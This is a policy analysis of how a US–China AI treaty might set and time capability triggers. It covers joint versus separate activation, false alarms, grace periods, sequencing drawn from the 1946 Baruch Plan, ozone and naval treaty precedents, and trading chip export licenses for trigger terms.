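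The difference matters because of who does the testing. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to recognize each other's results. Under separate activation, CAISI's finding about an American model would stop only American work. Under joint activation, it would also stop work in China, on evidence that no Chinese official had checked. Barten's later article in the South China Morning Post argues that the network of institutes must include China. A joint rule would need at least that, and Chinese testers would also need access to the American model whose score stopped their own laboratories.

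### Hidden crossings, false alarms and third states

Joint activation changes who has a reason to cheat. Suppose the leader crosses 160 hours and hides it for three months, by which time its models have reached about 285 hours. Under separate activation, the follower may improve only to 160 hours, so the leader keeps three months of lead that it should have lost. Under joint activation, the follower keeps improving during the concealment, and both stop when it is discovered. They are still four months apart, so the leader has gained ability but no extra lead.

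Joint activation, however, gives the follower a stronger temptation to cheat. Under separate activation it can catch up legally, but under joint activation it must stop at 74 hours while its rival already has a system proven to be better. Gan finds that this temptation grows during a pause because chips keep improving and accumulating. A follower that starts six months behind and secretly resumes work would catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, in 8.6 months a year later, and in 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough in the first month but too slow by the twelfth.

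With Gan's payoffs, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side after about 19 months. He made up those payoffs for illustration, so the trend is more informative than the date. He also assumes that the follower resumes its whole program in secret. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project believes that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and Thiergart are less confident that small sites are harmless, since several groups of about 5,000 chips could train one large model together. They suggest limiting the connections between groups, so that a data center can serve customers but can't join such a run.

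False alarms also do more harm under a joint rule. Suppose evaluators test ten developers near the threshold every quarter, and each test has a 2 percent chance of wrongly placing a model above the threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 55 percent (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). A false alarm would start the limits in one country under separate activation and in both under joint activation. If a second, independent test with the same error rate must confirm the result before the limits begin, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to under 2 percent.

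A trailing state that expected to fall further behind as American laboratories automated their research might deliberately publish an inflated score to freeze both countries early. A state's own announcement should therefore start only the confirming test.

A third state raises a different problem. If the trigger fires when "any state" crosses the threshold, the United States and China would have to stop work because of a laboratory that neither controls, while that laboratory kept working. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an outsider that had been far behind and has just acquired enough chips to train at the treaty's limit. He thinks the parties should then be free to withdraw after four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest large data center so far took to build. At the current rate, the time horizon of the outsider's models would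 roughly double during those four months.

### The fourteen-inch gun

In 1936, Britain, the United States and France wanted to extend the limits of the 1922 Washington naval treaty, but Japan, one of its five signatories, had given notice that it would leave. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows how they allowed for a rival that might not join. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches for everyone if any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to it by 1 April 1937.

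Britain proposed the 14-inch limit. Naval Gazing (2019) explains that the British doubted anyone could build a balanced ship with 16-inch guns at the required speed within the 35,000-ton limit, while the naval history site Navy General Board attributes the proposal largely to cost. Japan never agreed, and the gun limit rose. By then Britain had laid down two battleships, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, with 14-inch guns. The Americans had designed their new ships to take either size and fitted 16-inch guns. Britain, which had built to its proposed limit before it was settled whether the limit would hold, ended up with the smaller guns.

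Another article covered the possibility that an outsider would build ships above the limits. A party that felt threatened had to notify the others and consult them. After three months, each party could exceed the limits as far as its security required. In 1938, when Japan would not disclose its building plans, the three governments kept a common limit on battleships but raised it to 45,000 tons.

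This suggests separate rules for parties and outsiders. If a party crosses the threshold, the limits could start for every party, while if an outsider crosses it, the parties would consult and then be allowed a matching, equal increase. If the threshold depends on who joins, say 160 hours if every state with a leading laboratory signs by a set date and 320 hours otherwise, no state should have to make a major concession before that date. The signatories of 1936 added that nothing in their treaty should be a precedent for any other, but a drafter can still borrow from it.

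### Unequal duties for ozone and climate

Joint and separate activation both assume that the two states eventually accept the same limit. Environmental treaties have often set lighter obligations for some states than for others, and the results have varied widely.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its original terms, set out in UNEP's *Article 5*, let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year delay its cuts by ten years, provided it did not exceed 0.3 kilograms in the meantime. It then had to make the same cuts as other countries.

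In 1990 the parties also agreed to help pay for developing countries' compliance. The amended text from UNEP states that these countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" financial help and the transfer of technology. A country that received too little of either could notify the other parties, who could not begin proceedings against it until they had met to discuss the case. China and India joined only after this bargain. The *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) also controls trade with countries outside it, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers.

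Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and use of CFCs almost ended. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 in much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to *Montreal Protocol*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. There was at least one serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

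The 1997 Kyoto Protocol used a list of countries, instead of a measured quantity, to determine who had to cut emissions. Industrial countries had to cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 percent on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, had no limits and no date for accepting any. That July, before negotiations ended, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any treaty that bound industrial countries unless developing countries also took on specific, scheduled commitments in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. The countries that stayed in largely met their targets, some by buying credits, while global carbon dioxide emissions rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012.

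Montreal would have come much closer to passing the Byrd–Hagel test than Kyoto did, because developing countries accepted a ceiling at once and scheduled cuts later. Montreal was also easier to agree on because few firms made CFCs, chemical companies soon had substitutes, and the United States stood to gain even from acting alone. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from nearly all economic activity. Scholefield and colleagues cite a finding that treaties on trade and finance, and those with enforcement mechanisms, have worked better than others. That fits Montreal's trade controls but doesn't separate their effect from that of cheap substitutes.

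The Kigali Amendment of 2016 applied the Montreal Protocol's method to HFCs, which replaced CFCs and turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. It has three schedules, each measured against a baseline of past use.

| Group | Limits begin | First cut | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 2019 | 2019 | 15 percent of baseline from 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | 2024 | 2029 | 20 percent from 2045 |
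| India, Pakistan, the Gulf states and a few others | 2028 | 2032 | 15 percent from 2047 |

The US Senate approved these terms in 2022, although it also declared, without dissent, that China was not a developing country. It is too early to judge Kigali, because developing countries have not yet reached their first cuts. An AI treaty should not copy the baseline Kigali set for China's group, which was average use in 2020–2022. Those years were still in the future when the parties agreed, so a country could get a larger allowance by using more.

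The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target. Governments must submit targets and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet the targets. Nearly every country joined, though the United States has left twice. UN projections of warming this century under current policies have since fallen from more than 3 degrees Celsius to slightly under 3, partly because of cheap solar power. An AI treaty on this model would let each government set its own threshold, and the leading country could choose one that its laboratories were years from reaching, so the model suits duties to report better than duties to stop.

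### Pricing a grace period

The Montreal terms would mean joint activation with a grace period here. Both states come under the treaty when the leader crosses the threshold, but the follower may continue for a few more months. Negotiators can measure this concession in months of lead. The table starts from the four-month lag and shows two kinds of follower. One keeps its old pace after the leader halts, and the other depends on the leader and would need 12 months to catch up, as in Gan's model.

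| Grace period (months) | Lag left, follower keeps its pace (months) | Lag left, follower depends on the leader (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

A three-month grace period would cut the leader's 4-month lead by 2.2 to 3 months. Full catch-up takes the dependent follower a year, but it gains fastest at the beginning, when there is most to copy, so an American delegation should not assume that a short grace period would give up little of the lead. Splitting the lag evenly would require a grace period of 2 months for one follower and about 2.7 months for the other.

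Because nobody knows which kind of follower China is, the clause should include a ceiling, as Montreal's did. Suppose the follower may continue for three months or until it reaches 120 hours, whichever comes first. At 120 hours it is 1.5 months behind, so the leader's loss can't exceed 2.5 months. The treaty should fix the ceiling either as a number at signing or as a share of the leader's score. If the ceiling depended on the follower's own level at some later date, the follower would race to raise its level before then, an incentive that Kigali's baseline also created.

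Eligibility also needs a measured test, and one based on a state's share of the world's AI computing power would avoid the problems with two alternatives. Calling China a developing country would provoke the Senate. Measuring computing power per person would make any populous country look harmless, although one well-equipped laboratory is equally dangerous in a country of ten million or a billion. With a cutoff of 15 percent of the world total, China would qualify on any of the counts by computing power, and it would lose the privilege if it caught up.

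A higher threshold for the follower is harder to justify. Under separate activation, letting China reach 200 hours while the United States stopped at 160 would put China ahead. A higher threshold makes sense only for compute, where a follower with less efficient methods might need more FLOP to build an equally capable model. To get one, the follower would have to prove that its methods were less efficient.

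The leader could instead compensate the follower for stopping early. Chips are the obvious form of compensation, but they raise problems of their own. Access to the leader's models would reduce the follower's losses from halting, since its hospitals and companies could use 160-hour systems that it was not allowed to build. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China would raise a common ceiling together and make the resulting models available worldwide. Other countries would get data centers and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

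Access has two drawbacks. The follower can train on the answers it receives, so the limits would have to cover distillation. The leader can also withdraw access, as Chinese officials saw this year when Washington took Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. Chips are harder to take back. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the AI Futures Project's proposal to make the gains reversible, for instance with switches that let each side destroy computing power the other added after the deal. Neither military is likely to welcome such a switch in its own country.

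### What each side would say against the compromise

Americans who want to preserve their country's lead would object to any grace period. Anthropic, whose chief executive supports slowing down, has also urged democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Those who want to preserve the lead would object even more to sharing research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favors sharing but acknowledges that the United States would lose much of its lead.

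Beijing would object to joint activation without a grace period. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment enforced by technology. He also thinks the concessions most attractive to China are the ones most likely to make Washington reject a deal. This second objection is strong against plans that let China catch up, but weaker against a grace period with a ceiling, because the leader keeps part of its lead and knows in advance how much it can lose.

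Another reason for China to be suspicious is that an American laboratory's progress would determine when the limits begin. A company could keep its models just under the 160-hour threshold, improve whatever the test didn't measure, and cross the threshold when its real lead was largest. The second indicator in the earlier draft, the share of research computation that no person approved, would make this harder, as would a fixed date after which the limits begin even if nobody has crossed the threshold.

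The hardest dispute may be over how far the follower trails the leader. Raschka's method put the lag at three months this week, while CAISI's April estimate was eight. A three-month grace period would erase most or all of the lag by the first estimate, but less than half of it by the second. Negotiators can avoid settling this by defining the grace period in test scores instead of months. If the follower may continue until it reaches three-quarters of the leader's score on the same tests, both sides know what it will be allowed to build, even if they never agree on how far behind it started.

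## Settle who has to act first

A grace period determines when each state must stop its research, but other duties come earlier. One state has to publish rules, admit inspectors or count chips before the other does, and it may get nothing in return. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1946, when they discussed putting atomic energy under international control and could not agree on whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

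### Two orders for giving up the bomb

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would run every dangerous atomic activity in the world, and license and inspect the rest. He had adapted the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), under which the United States would disclose its secrets in stages. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how only after the authority was working and punishments for violators were in place.

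Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's taking effect, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). One committee would organize the exchange of scientific information, another would see that countries kept the agreement, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, the American embassy in Moscow called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" because it obscured the question of inspection.

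The table shows both orders. Baruch left the middle stages to be settled in the treaty, so the rows for those stages follow the order his speech implied.

| Stage | United States gives up or reveals | Soviet Union gives up or reveals | What each still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch:** talks | Enough information to judge the plan | Nothing | US: its bombs. Soviet Union: a secret bomb program |
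| **Baruch:** survey of uranium and thorium | More technical information | The location and size of its deposits | US: its bombs, and plants making more. Soviet Union: its program, now easier to find |
| **Baruch:** authority takes over dangerous plants | Its plants | Its plants, and so its bomb program | US: its bombs. Soviet Union: its army |
| **Baruch:** control fully working | Its bombs and full know-how | Nothing more | Both: licensed peaceful work |
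| **Gromyko:** treaty takes effect | The production of bombs | A promise to make none | US: its bombs, for three months. Soviet Union: a program nobody inspects |
| **Gromyko:** three months later | All its bombs | Nothing | US: plants and know-how. Soviet Union: the same program |
| **Gromyko:** committees at work | Scientific information | Scientific information | Both: a veto over sanctions |

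If Baruch's process had collapsed after the survey, the United States would still have had its bombs, and it would have known where Soviet uranium lay, which would have helped it choose bombing targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington would have lost little by leaving halfway. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace made the same criticism to President Harry Truman that summer. He wrote that the Soviets had "two cards", American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

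If Gromyko's process had collapsed after three months, the United States would have destroyed its weapons while the Soviet program went on unseen. The United States would have lost few weapons, since it had only 13 bombs even at the end of 1947, and it would have kept the plants to make more. But it had sent most of its army home after the war. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, Washington refused to surrender the bomb without adequate controls because it saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe.

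### The veto and the vote

Much of the public argument was about punishment. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto sanctions in the Security Council, and Baruch wanted to stop them from using the veto to protect a country that broke the atomic treaty. Wallace and others replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the rest could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise on it.

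On 30 December, the commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune* that Gromyko accepted majority decisions for the daily work of inspectors but not for sanctions.

After ten of the commission's twelve members sided with Washington, Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal." Moscow had reason to disagree, because Baruch's text of 5 December, which Gromyko (1946) cabled home in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, would have let the same commission decide when each stage was complete, and therefore when the United States had to give up its bombs. A scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation had already predicted that any controlling organization would in reality probably be American.

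The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council never adopted the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Whether any order could have worked

Wallace (1946) thought a deal was still possible. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, he urged Truman to negotiate a treaty with "a definite sequence of events" and warned that the talks were heading for deadlock. Truman later asked him to resign.

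Historians are more pessimistic. David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin launched a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Holloway doubts that Stalin was softening when he approved a proposal for permanent international control, with its own inspection bodies, in November 1946. He thinks Stalin wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its nuclear monopoly while offering an alternative that looked reasonable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

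Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan talks had more than enough reasons to fail and that better diplomacy would not have saved them. They list the plan's stages among the basic obstacles, because a stage that protects one side exposes the other. Only very different circumstances might have helped, such as equal military strength or, as one historian has speculated, Stalin's death in 1945. Some historians think Baruch wanted to protect his country in case the Soviets broke their word, while at least one calls the plan a propaganda ploy. If either side was negotiating for show, its objections to the order of the stages were a pretext.

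By January 1952 both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb, and Moscow proposed that the ban on atomic weapons and "strict international control" begin simultaneously. The proposal addressed who had to act first, but the control body would have had no right to interfere in countries' domestic affairs, so the two sides still disagreed about inspection.

### The argument returns in 2026

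Chinese commentators now want the United States to go first. The August Yuyuantantian post said Washington should bind its own companies before asking China to restrict models. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI giants need to hit the brakes first* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the "leading, highest-risk driver" should slow down before anyone else. It calls a global timeout unfair because the United States has already made enormous gains while most countries are only starting to catch up.

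American leaders would rather keep their lead. In September Trump said the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, as Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would cost the country its edge, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Even Amodei, when he called for a slowdown, asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. To Beijing this resembles the order Baruch proposed, in which the leader keeps its advantage until the follower has accepted control.

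The comparison fits the Chinese side less well. Xinhua's demand resembles Gromyko's because both would have the leading state give up capability first. But Yuyuantantian's conditions of audits and disclosure would require Washington to give up only a small fraction of what Moscow asked for in 1946.

An American proposal could also unintentionally repeat Baruch's mistake, for example by making a census of AI chips the first stage. American companies' chips are mostly known already, but a census would reveal how many smuggled chips China has and where they are. Beijing would be giving up one of its best bargaining advantages, much as Moscow would have done by opening its uranium deposits to a survey.

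The US lead is also smaller than it was in 1946. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years, whereas its public AI models lead by somewhere between three and eight months. Going first would therefore mean giving up a few months' lead rather than sole possession of a weapon. Even a few months can matter a lot. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, while AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful.

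Truman's government controlled the plants it was offering to hand over, but private companies do the AI research, and Washington can't promise that OpenAI or Anthropic will stop anything until a law or an order binds them. This gives China's first condition a practical justification, whatever its motive, because a treaty partner needs to know that the other government can keep its promises.

The third difference is speed. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, which left time for an authority to open offices and survey mines. If each stage of an AI agreement took a year, METR's time horizon could grow about a thousandfold over three stages, and the last stage would limit systems that nobody had imagined at signing.

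Some Chinese advisers may object to limits on AI development regardless of who acts first. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that rules should make systems trustworthy without holding back progress (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). If Beijing shares his view, changing who acts first will not produce a limit, just as it probably would not have in 1946. American negotiators can test this by offering to act at the same time. If Beijing objected only to going first, it should then become easier to deal with. If it refuses, it has some other objection.

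### Small steps at the same time

The Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao advises against seeking a comprehensive "grand bargain" at this stage, according to Phoenix TV's *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题，清华学者：AI管控须坚持对等原则* (2026). He wants China and the United States to take issues separately and reciprocally.

Acting in small steps limits the damage from a broken promise. If a leader that is four months ahead pauses for six months while it waits for inspections, a follower that keeps its pace can overtake it. If the leader pauses for two weeks and extends the pause only after the follower has admitted the first inspectors, it risks an eighth of its lead. The last step is the weak point, because a state that has already received everything loses nothing by cheating then. Both sides should therefore keep receiving something valuable after the last step, such as access to each other's models or test results.

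The two sides' steps will often differ in kind, so acting on the same day does not make them equal. Negotiators can check a sequence by estimating what each step costs each side. If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the leader's cost at step *i* and *b*<sub>i</sub> the follower's, the gap after step *k* is

$$G_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a_i - b_i)$$

Suppose sealing research records is a burden of 1 for each side. A chip census is a burden of 1 for the leader and 4 for the follower, admitting outside assessors is 4 and 2, and the limits themselves are 6 and 5. Each side's total is 12, so the complete deal is balanced. The table shows the largest gap between the two running totals before the deal is complete.

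| Order, after both sides seal their records | Largest gap | Who has paid more at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Chip census, assessors, limits | 3 | Follower |
| Assessors, chip census, limits | 2 | Leader |
| Census and assessors together, then limits | 1 | Follower |
| Leader's limits, census, assessors, follower's limits | 6 | Leader |

The figures for each side's burden are invented, and each government would exaggerate its own. But negotiators can also spot a badly ordered sequence without numbers. They can ask, at each stage, who would gain by walking out there. If it is always the same side, the sequence favors that side. Another sign is a large duty with no date. Baruch's plan had no date for the end of American bomb production, and Gromyko's offered little detail on inspection. A third sign is a deciding body where one side can outvote the other. For AI, the panel that rules on indicators,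 which has a chair from a third country, could also decide whether a stage is complete.

### Steps that can be undone, and measurement before limits

Steps that each side can undo should come early. A laboratory can end a pause in a day, though it can't recover the lost time, and a sealed record reveals nothing until its owner opens it. Disclosure can't be undone, because a rival can't forget where the chips are. Under Baruch's plan, the first big Soviet contribution was to be information it couldn't take back. An AI agreement could have a third party collect both countries' chip totals and release them together, with locations disclosed only once limits are in force.

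Measurement is a natural early stage because it doesn't stop anyone's work. Like calibration, it should have an end date and start with public models, which expose the fewest secrets. Yuyuantantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) proposes that the two governments first agree what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, then settle which incidents each must report, how fast and with what information. It argues that without reports, nobody can collect the cases needed to learn how the risks develop. The article also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggests that his state could move first while Washington is slow. State rules would give Beijing some of the proof it wants without requiring federal action. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Companies in both countries could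 take on this duty from the same day.

### A three-month deal, then a longer one

One American proposal from 2026 assumes there will be no time for careful stages. In its scenario, a president becomes alarmed about AI systems that nobody can control and calls an emergency meeting, as Kennedy did in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The government then has two to four weeks to reach a first deal.

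That interim deal would give the two countries about three months. It would impose strict requirements on the largest data centers, mostly through executive orders, to delay the training of a model capable of recursive self-improvement. American companies would sign a voluntary charter and check one another's compliance. Inspectors, satellites and spies would do the monitoring, since there wouldn't be time to establish trust in new technology. The two countries would use the three months to build better methods of verification and negotiate a lasting agreement, with Congress and other countries involved. A last phase would allow superintelligence if people wanted it and knew how to build it safely.

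The proposal partly meets China's demand by letting the United States carry out part of the interim deal alone, but says that it should not go far without Beijing. It estimates that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where American companies stopped. A three-month American pause would then leave much of the lead, but with Raschka's three-month lag, it could use up nearly all of it. The United States can therefore carry out the first phase and keep much of its lead only if the longer estimate is right. A voluntary charter also may not convince Beijing that the companies are bound.

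The proposal raises the question of how the two sides would leave the deal if it failed, but leaves it open. The drafters would have to settle it, because who acts first also matters when a deal ends. If the limits lapse after three months, the side that is keener to resume can stall until then. If they continue until both sides agree to end them, neither may dare to sign. A single automatic extension of three months would reduce both problems, and requiring 30 days' public notice before either country restarts would prevent a secret head start. The duties to report incidents and seal records could continue even if the limits ended, so that a second attempt at a deal would not have to start from nothing.

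## Decide whether to trade chip access for trigger terms

A state that trails in AI gives up some of its chance to catch up when it accepts a trigger, and it will want something in return. China has usually asked for American AI chips. Washington could offer them in exchange for terms it wants, such as a lower threshold or joint activation. But chips also change how soon China reaches the trigger, so supplying them would change the effect of the agreed terms.

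### What Washington allows and what Beijing buys

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022 and still bans the most advanced ones. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department reviews applications to sell the H200 or similar chips to buyers in China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

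By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so the approved chips would have added more than 40 percent to the roughly two million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025.

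Most of the US-approved H200s never arrived because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

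Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries, but Washington announced a rule on 16 November that restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license to supply a data center if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The limit equals about 760 H200s, which would need about four centuries to perform 10²⁸ FLOP. The rule counts data centers together if a network lets them work as one, a definition that treaty drafters could borrow for training runs split across sites.

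The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI talks, so the Treasury is already involved in both chip controls and the talks. On 20 November he said no further restrictions on the older chips were needed.

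China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it contradicted what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

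### Rare earths

China's most powerful countermeasure would be to withhold rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced export controls under which officials would review, case by case, any sale for making the most advanced chips. Washington now reviews H200 sales in much the same way.

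Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the American half in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The two governments have already traded one export control for another. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and the chip dispute was still unresolved after the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

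### How joining two issues can make or break a deal

In diplomacy, linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations*, explain why it can help. Many agreements would produce a net gain but leave one side worse off. The winner could pay the loser, but governments find open payments hard to defend at home. They can instead link an issue that favors one side with an issue that favors the other. The table gives an invented example.

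| Agreement | Gain to the United States | Gain to China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | +5 | −3 |
| Chip licenses alone | −2 | +4 |
| Trigger and chip licenses | +3 | +1 |

China would refuse the trigger and the United States would refuse the licenses, but both would sign the package.

The result depends on how much the chips cost Washington. China needs at least 3 units to make up for the trigger. If every unit that chips give China costs the United States *r* units, the price is 3*r*, and Washington still gains as long as

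$$5 - 3r > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad r < 1.67$$

Much of the American argument over chips is about the size of *r*. Supporters of sales think it is low, because Nvidia earns revenue and Chinese developers keep relying on American hardware. Opponents think it is higher, because every chip helps China's army and hackers as well as its laboratories. The trade works even at *r* = 1, when the chips only move an advantage from one country to the other, because the trigger creates a gain of 2 to share.

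Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation Arithmetic*, shows that adding an issue can also destroy a deal. Suppose an alert channel for AI incidents is worth 1 to each side, so both would accept it alone. Negotiators then combine it with the trigger, worth 5 to the United States, and chip licenses, worth −7. The package is worth −1 to the United States, which refuses it, and both sides lose the channel.

Linkage also lets a quarrel over one issue spread to the other, as the quarrel over chips did in Geneva in 2024. Fear of a quarrel can also discourage enforcement. Washington suspects the Singapore company Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If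 a trigger depended on chip sales, officials would have a similar reason to overlook a breach of the trigger.

### How chips move the trigger date

In the earlier example of a compute trigger at 10²⁸ FLOP, the leader reaches the trigger after about 8 months. The follower, whose largest run grows fourfold a year from 10²⁷ FLOP, reaches it after about 20 months. If extra chips raised that growth to eightfold a year, the follower would reach it after about 13 months (12 × ln 10 / ln 8). The table covers two other concessions.

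| Chips for the follower | Follower reaches 10²⁸ FLOP (months) | Leader stops alone for (months) | Follower's largest run when the leader stops (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fourfold growth | 20 | 12 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Eightfold growth throughout | 13 | 5 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Eightfold growth for six months, then fourfold | 17 | 9 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| One delivery that doubles the largest run now, then fourfold growth | 14 | 6 | 5.0 × 10²⁷ |

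Under separate activation, the chips strengthen China but also bring forward the date on which it has to stop, so the United States spends 5 months under limits alone instead of 12. An American delegation that has failed to win joint activation might find this attractive. Its critics would object that the chips bring a second country to the dangerous level 7 months earlier.

Under joint activation, both countries stop after 8 months whatever the follower has. The last column shows that the chips would raise China's largest run from 25 to 40 percent of the threshold for as long as the limits last. Beijing would therefore want the chips before the trigger fires, and Washington would prefer to send them afterward, when the limits already cap what laboratories can train with them.

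Chips would also affect a trigger based on tests, but by a less predictable amount. If they let the follower double its time horizon every 3 months instead of every 3.6, it would reach 160 hours after 11 months instead of 13, about 2 months behind the leader. Large shipments could even make China ineligible for a grace period, if eligibility required having less than 15 percent of the world's AI computing power.

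These dates assume that one laboratory can use the new chips together. At full speed, the 879,868 approved chips could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in about 130 days, but the department divided them among many buyers. Tencent's 150,000 chips would need just over two years. A license that allowed buyers to pool their chips would therefore be a larger concession than one that covered the same number of chips without pooling.

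### Pressure first, or chips kept apart

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, thinks Washington should tighten controls before it seeks limits on AI. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that Beijing won't accept real constraints while it believes it can catch up. He estimates that strict controls could widen the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. China might then see even modest limits on American AI as a gain, and it would comply because it feared detection and reprisal. He rejects both helping China catch up in the hope of good faith and waiting for an AI disaster to change its mind.

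Under this plan, the pressure would work only after the limits should have started, unless the threshold were much higher. A lead can't grow by more than one month per month, so going from 8 months to 18 would take at least 10 months even if Chinese progress stopped completely. In the earlier example, American models pass the 160-hour trigger after about 9 months. A government with a two-year lead might also see less reason to accept limits on itself.

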